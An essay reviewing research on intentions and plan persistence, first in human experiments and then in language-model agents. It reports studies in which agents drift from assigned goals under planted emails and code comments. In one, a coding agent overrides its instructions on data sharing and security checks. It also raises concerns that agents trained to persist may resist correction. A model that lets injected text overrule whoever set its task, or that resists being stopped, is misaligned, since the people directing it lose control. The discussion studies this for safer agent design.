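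The same defence is weaker for the fishing game, where offers changed sharply and often, players could compare three bars at a glance, and holding on to a goal too long meant filling fewer nets. Holton and colleagues think a narrow focus is useful outside the laboratory, where changing tasks takes effort and distractions are plentiful. That is plausible, but their experiment did not measure it. Players who persisted more in the scanner also tended to persist more afterwards, which is some evidence that habits of reconsideration are real dispositions, as the two-tier view requires. But both sessions used the same game on the same day, so it is unclear how far such a habit extends.

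If these habits are good ones, people should be less likely to keep a goal when keeping it loses them more, and to some extent they are. Card players chose the easy set more often when its advantage was larger, and students went for a leftover dot only 17 per cent of the time when it was five steps further away than the new one. A stronger test would vary how hard the options are to compare. Cheng and colleagues suggest an experiment along these lines, because re-planning on an open grid is so easy that saving effort may not explain why people avoid it.

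A student who kept heading for the farther restaurant would violate Bratman's requirement to reconsider in obvious cases only if she saw that the other one was nearer. None of the students later reported anything odd about the last drift, but they could have seen which restaurant was nearer without noticing the manipulation. Given the results on attention, some over-persistence probably happens because people don't notice that the other option is nearer. Recording where they look just after the drift would help to show how much.

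These experiments cannot settle whether persisting is rational, because the experimenters chose the standard of success, whether fewest steps or most nets. A student who wanted only her bonus made a mistake by walking two extra steps, even though most of the others did the same. If she also cared about finishing what she had started, the detour may have been worth it to her, but her score would not reflect that.

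## Tests of language-model agents on long tasks

A student who kept heading for the farther restaurant may have decided to go there, or she may have pressed the same key twice without looking. It is just as hard to tell why a language-model agent continues a task. These agents often write down what they plan to do, but a written plan need not be an intention.

### A written plan and an intention

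A language-model agent works from a text called its context. This usually starts with a system prompt, where whoever runs the agent sets its task, followed by a record of what the agent has done and observed. At each step, the model reads the context and produces the next action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) built agents whose context also contained their latest plan. At any step, an agent could write a new plan to replace the old one, or just act.

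Nothing in this arrangement stops the model from replacing the old plan at every step, or from leaving it in place and ignoring it. On the planning theory, an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and rules out conflicting options before the agent weighs them. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) adds that intentions guide and monitor an action while it is under way. He suggests testing programs for such functions separately, since a program may have only some of them.

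Some evidence suggests that a written plan can control what an agent does. After training, one of Paglieri and colleagues' agents followed human-written plans and completed Crafter, a survival game, by collecting diamonds. None of the agents did this with their own plans. But an agent that follows whatever plan it currently has may still abandon that plan at the next step.

A test for the other two roles could copy the case of the two women outside the theatre. Suppose an agent is booking a trip and finds a hotel that might be slightly better than the one in its plan, but it would need ten more searches to find out. An agent with no plan still has to choose a hotel, so it may as well search. An agent that intends to book the planned hotel should usually do so without searching, but it should reconsider if the other hotel offers the same room at half the price. If the written plan doesn't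 affect how many searches the agent runs, it isn't functioning as an intention.

The test would also have to rule out imitation, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context. An agent that has taken thirty similar actions may take another regardless of its plan. An experimenter could change either the plan or the record of past actions, leave the other alone, and see which one the agent follows.

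### Losing an assigned goal

Most experiments on long tasks have measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its system prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models released in 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. Each quarter the agent could buy shares in profitable companies or in companies with low emissions, but no company was both. The researchers sent the agent news stories and emails that favoured the goal it had not been given, without telling it to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests as instructed without these messages, minus the share it invests as instructed with them. If the share falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.3.

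When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human manager told to maximise profit, who then hears from one stakeholder after another about emissions, might conclude that the firm cares about both.

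In another test, the agent had to pursue profit only until the fund reached a set size, and then return to its real goal of low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini's drifted substantially after 16. The agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones, although the prompt included an instruction to sell.

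Arike and colleagues call both results goal drift, but they are opposite faults. An agent that gives in to emails drops its goal too easily, while one that still holds its profitable shares after its temporary goal has expired has kept that goal too long, or at least failed to revise the rest of its plan.

To look for the cause, the researchers also replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token (the unit of text a model reads and writes). Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour. The researchers treat the evidence as only suggestive because most of the correlations behind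 it were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading tests with models released in 2025, using ten runs for each experiment.

| What the agent had to do | Result for the 2025 models |
| --- | --- |
| Keep maximising profit for 30 steps under pressure | Almost no drift |
| Return to profit after taking over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 steps | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently |
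| Return to its main goal after 32 steps of a temporary one | Most did, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted |
| Adopt the opposite goal after 15 steps, when the researchers rewrote the system prompt | GPT and Gemini models switched, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not |

The newer models largely lacked the weakness seen in the original experiment, but the record of past actions still strongly influenced some of them. The last row is close to the test that separates a plan from a record, because the researchers changed the instruction and left the record unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the record. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually followed the new instruction.

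The first two models may not be rigid. The researchers changed the goal by rewriting the prompt at the top of the context, and they sent no message announcing the change. The context must then have looked like a record of the model disobeying its instructions for fifteen quarters without anyone objecting. A person who found her instructions rewritten overnight might also wonder which version to believe. A fairer test of rigidity would tell the model that the goal had changed.

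A low drift score can also be bad, because the score measures only whether an agent follows its instructions, regardless of whether the instructions are good. Menon and colleagues ran a second simulation in which the agent had to rank emergency patients by whether they were insured, while messages and deaths in the queue put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Most of the 2025 models drifted little, so they kept ranking patients by insurance even though critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step.

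In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 twelve coding requests in a row, ten times for each condition. In one condition, the standing instructions told the agent to pass on users' records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. GPT-5 mini broke this instruction nearly every time when the code contained comments in favour of privacy, and never without them. In another condition, the instructions told the agent to skip a repeated security check to save time. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking that instruction in every run.

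Pressure in the opposite direction had much less effect. When the instructions favoured privacy or security and the comments favoured usefulness or convenience, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never departed from the instructions, though Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes abandoned privacy. Saebo and colleagues infer that these agents hold some values more strongly than others, and they warn that an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security concern.

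Some of the comments, however, contained serious news. One was a compliance notice that banned raw user data from the output, effective immediately. According to the notice, outside auditors had found such data there, and the legal department had said this could lead to major fines. A human programmer who read this would be wrong to ignore it. On Bratman's account, it is a trigger for reconsidering her plan, and perhaps an obvious one. But she could reconsider without changing the code on her own authority, by stopping to ask. In the experiment, a refusal counted as neither obeying nor breaking the instruction. The agents' mistake was to let anyone who could write a comment overrule whoever had set the task.

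Tests that simulate businesses run for much longer but reveal less about commitment. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine. Each job is simple, yet performance often deteriorates over a long run. According to *AutoVend* (2026), its successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the simulation to a year, and other benchmarks cover online shops and a supermarket. Most of these benchmarks judge an agent mainly by how much money it makes. An agent could lose money by abandoning a good plan, sticking to a bad one, or pricing its drinks badly, and the final balance doesn't show which of these failures occurred. *AutoVend* makes a similar point about final results in general.

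An agent with a written plan can still fail slowly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible. Schwenkler's writer loses his morning in the same way. A check at the end of the task may find the problem only after the agent has wasted most of its effort, so the paper proposes a second agent that monitors the first and corrects it as it works.

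### How often to make a new plan

Paglieri and colleagues asked how often an agent should replan. They varied how often it did so in Crafter and in a game where the agent searches a network for a target but can see only the nearby part. The table gives their results for Crafter. The larger model had no special training, while they trained the smaller one first on example games and then by rewarding success.

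| Model | When it makes a plan | Reward | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, trained | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

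The larger model did worse when it planned at every step than when it planned every four steps, and planning at every step made it write more than three times as much text. Both games pause while the agent thinks, so lost time cannot explain the worse results. A language model that plans again when nothing has changed may produce a different plan, whereas a Tileworld agent should produce the same one.

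Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with identical exits four steps away on either side, and each new plan picks a direction at random. If it replans every four steps, it gets out in four steps. On average, it needs eight steps if it replans every two steps, and sixteen if it replans at every step. The agent benefits from sticking to a plan even though deliberation takes no time and neither exit is better. Switching between equally good options could regularly waste steps for a program whose deliberation is partly random, though philosophers have mostly treated such switching as a curiosity.

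The network game offers some evidence of this. The agent that planned at every step most often turned back to a point it had just left, and it succeeded less often than agents that planned less. Agents that never planned also turned back often. Indecision may be only part of the explanation, since frequent planning also fills the context with text that can distract the model. Results also differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never or almost never planned, perhaps because the game was easy enough for it to play without a plan.

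Paglieri and colleagues express the choice as a comparison. An agent should make a new plan when

expected gain from a new plan > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

This resembles Russell and Wefald's formula, with an added penalty for instability. The penalty is assumed to rise with how often the agent plans and to fall as its plans get better, reaching zero for a perfect planner. If so, better models' plans will need less protection from replanning.

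No agent worked out this formula as it played. The researchers first told untrained models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. The small model learned when to plan, and it slightly outscored the large one while writing 85 per cent fewer tokens than the large model's best version. The example games were essential, because a small model that learned from rewards alone did worse when it could plan (0.210) than when it could not (0.274).

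It is less clear that the trained agent reopened its plans for good reasons. Another language model judged that the agent had completed 20 per cent of its plans within fifteen steps and had replaced 41 per cent for good reasons. The judge also counted a replacement as justified when the old plan was finished, so the two groups may overlap. At least 39 per cent of the plans were therefore in neither group, though the agent may have completed some of them later.

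An agent can also commit itself by planning beyond what it has observed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned only over what they had observed with agents that guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when an action failed. Both kinds solved about the same number of problems. When searching nine rooms for a coin, the guessing agents had many more failed attempts. They called the model about 40 per cent less often, but only when the researchers gave them accurate statistics about how the rooms tended to connect. The other agents never received these statistics, so better information may partly explain the reduction in calls.

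The guessing agents also tended to treat the statistics as facts. If each connection holds 83 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a route that depends on five of them will work only 39 per cent of the time. A long plan may therefore be worth making even if it deserves little confidence. It does well in this game because a failed move loses little and the agent learns at once that its guess was wrong. Long plans also do well on well-defined data tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a study of such tasks in which agents that made a full plan and revised it when needed were as accurate as agents that thought afresh at every step, and used a half to a third of the tokens. An agent that sends payments based on a guess may lose more before it finds out that the guess was wrong.

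### What behaviour can reveal about inner states

Arike and colleagues say that they describe behaviour and make no claims about what goes on inside a model. At the end of some runs, they asked the agents what goal they had been following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, GPT-4o mini did so in most runs, and the answers agreed well with the drift scores. But an agent that has just read a long record of buying profitable shares can infer from it that its goal was profit, as any other reader could, so its answer is weak evidence of a state that had been guiding it all along.

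Bratman defined intentions by what they do, so an agent would have something that functions as an intention if it acted on a plan, used the plan to filter its options and reconsidered it only in obvious cases. Better tests, such as the hotel test and the swapping of plans and records, could show this without anyone looking inside the model. They could not show whether the agent cares about its plan, experiences anything when it gives the plan up, or has a distinct state of intending. Bratman and Sinhababu disagree about whether even people have such a state.

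### Where to keep a plan and when to reopen it

A designer has to decide where to store the agent's commitments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "task contract" that is fixed when the agent accepts a task. The contract records the desired outcome, what lies outside the task, what counts as evidence of success, the limits on the agent and who has authority over it. The plan can then change while the standard of success stays the same. This fits Bratman's picture of a person who holds to an end while changing the means.

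However, an agent can fail to act on a goal it has stored. In the stock-trading tests, the goal usually stayed in the system prompt throughout, but some agents still drifted from it. A separate program that compared each purchase with the contract would be more reliable than a reminder.

One could extend this idea by joining a language model to a BDI program. The program would store the intentions and filter new options against them, as in IRMA, and the model would suggest means and deliberate when the program called on it. To save time, the filter would have to work without calling the model. It could compare dates, budgets and permissions, but it would miss conflicts that can be found only by understanding a text. Some of Huang and colleagues' agents have part of this design, because the model describes the world in a formal language and a conventional planner works out the actions. But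 the model can revise that description in every round, and the agents have no store of intentions to protect the resulting plan.

The events that lead an agent to reconsider a plan should depend on the task. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that includes robots, suggests that an agent can commit for longer while moving through empty space and should check again sooner when something moves unexpectedly, or when the agent is very uncertain or about to do something irreversible. Unlike Bratman's triggers, an upcoming irreversible step gives the agent no new information, but it is a good time to reconsider because reconsidering after the step would be too late to help.

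Once part of a plan has failed, the agent can repair it, start again or give up. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, a theoretical paper, compares the value of the three choices roughly as follows:

- Repair: *V* − quality lost − cost of repairing − *s* × number of steps changed
- Replan: *V* − cost of replanning − *s* × number of steps changed
- Abandon: *W*

Here *V* is the value of the best plan still available, *W* is the value of doing something else, such as handing the task back to a person, and *s* is the trouble each changed step causes people or agents relying on the old plan.

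Suppose an airline cancels one flight in a trip worth 100 units. Repairing the plan changes two bookings and makes the trip worth 6 units less than replanning from scratch, which changes eight. Either option takes 2 units of effort. If nobody relies on the bookings, repairing is worth 92 and replanning 98. If each change causes 2 units of trouble, repairing is worth 88 and replanning 82. At 1 unit per change, both are worth 90.

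Tewari concludes that if replanning comes to require no resources, an agent will have no reason to keep a plan except that others depend on it. This fits the earlier argument that even an agent with unlimited time would need to be reliable. But Tewari's main model assumes that a new plan is always the best one available. Paglieri and colleagues found that their agents turned back more often when they planned at every step, which suggests that language models do not yet satisfy this assumption. Tewari checked the mathematics by computer, which does not test how real agents behave.

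The amount of repair also depends on how the plan's steps depend on one another. If each step in a ten-step plan depends on the one before and a random step fails, an average of 5.5 steps need rechecking, including the failed one. If the plan consists of two separate chains of five, the average is 3, and if no step depends on another, it is 1. A designer can therefore make plans easier to keep by avoiding needless dependencies. Makowski's advice to leave means open and have substitutes ready has a similar purpose.

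### Who may cancel a commitment

The planning theory defends an agent's resistance to its own second thoughts, but it gives the agent no reason to resist when the person it is working for says stop. If a customer cancels his order for a table in good time, the carpenter doesn't ask whether finishing tables is a good habit in the long run. She stops because she was making the table for him. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, an assistant should hold its goal relative to the user's still wanting the task done, and drop the goal when the user no longer does.

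An agent should not weigh an instruction to stop against the work it has already done. If stopping would harm somebody who is relying on the task, the agent should tell the user at once, but it should not carry on against the user's wishes. Designers should distinguish resistance to drift from resistance to correction, because training an agent to persist might strengthen both. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct.

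An agent's behaviour on one kind of test may not predict its behaviour on another. In a further experiment, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit and a user's message immediately told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except those two GPT models, yet it was among the most likely to drift in other experiments. None of these experiments simply told an agent to stop in the middle of a task, so they do not show how readily it would.

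Whether an agent should follow the user in such a conflict depends on who has authority over which decisions. A company might reasonably let only its own staff change an agent's goal but let any customer stop the work being done for her. A comment in a file should not be able to do either, though it may give the agent a reason to pause and ask. If the task contract recorded these permissions, the agent would not have to infer them from the tone of a message.

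Stopping a task partway also leaves things to clean up. An agent that has booked a flight and half the hotels for a trip can drop its remaining intentions at once, but the bookings still exist. Cancelling them could incur fees, and keeping them could also be expensive. If the agent may do whatever it thinks necessary to clean up, it could spend another hour on unrequested work after being told to stop. It is safer for the agent to halt, list what it has done, and take only the clean-up steps that the user approved in advance or approves at that point.
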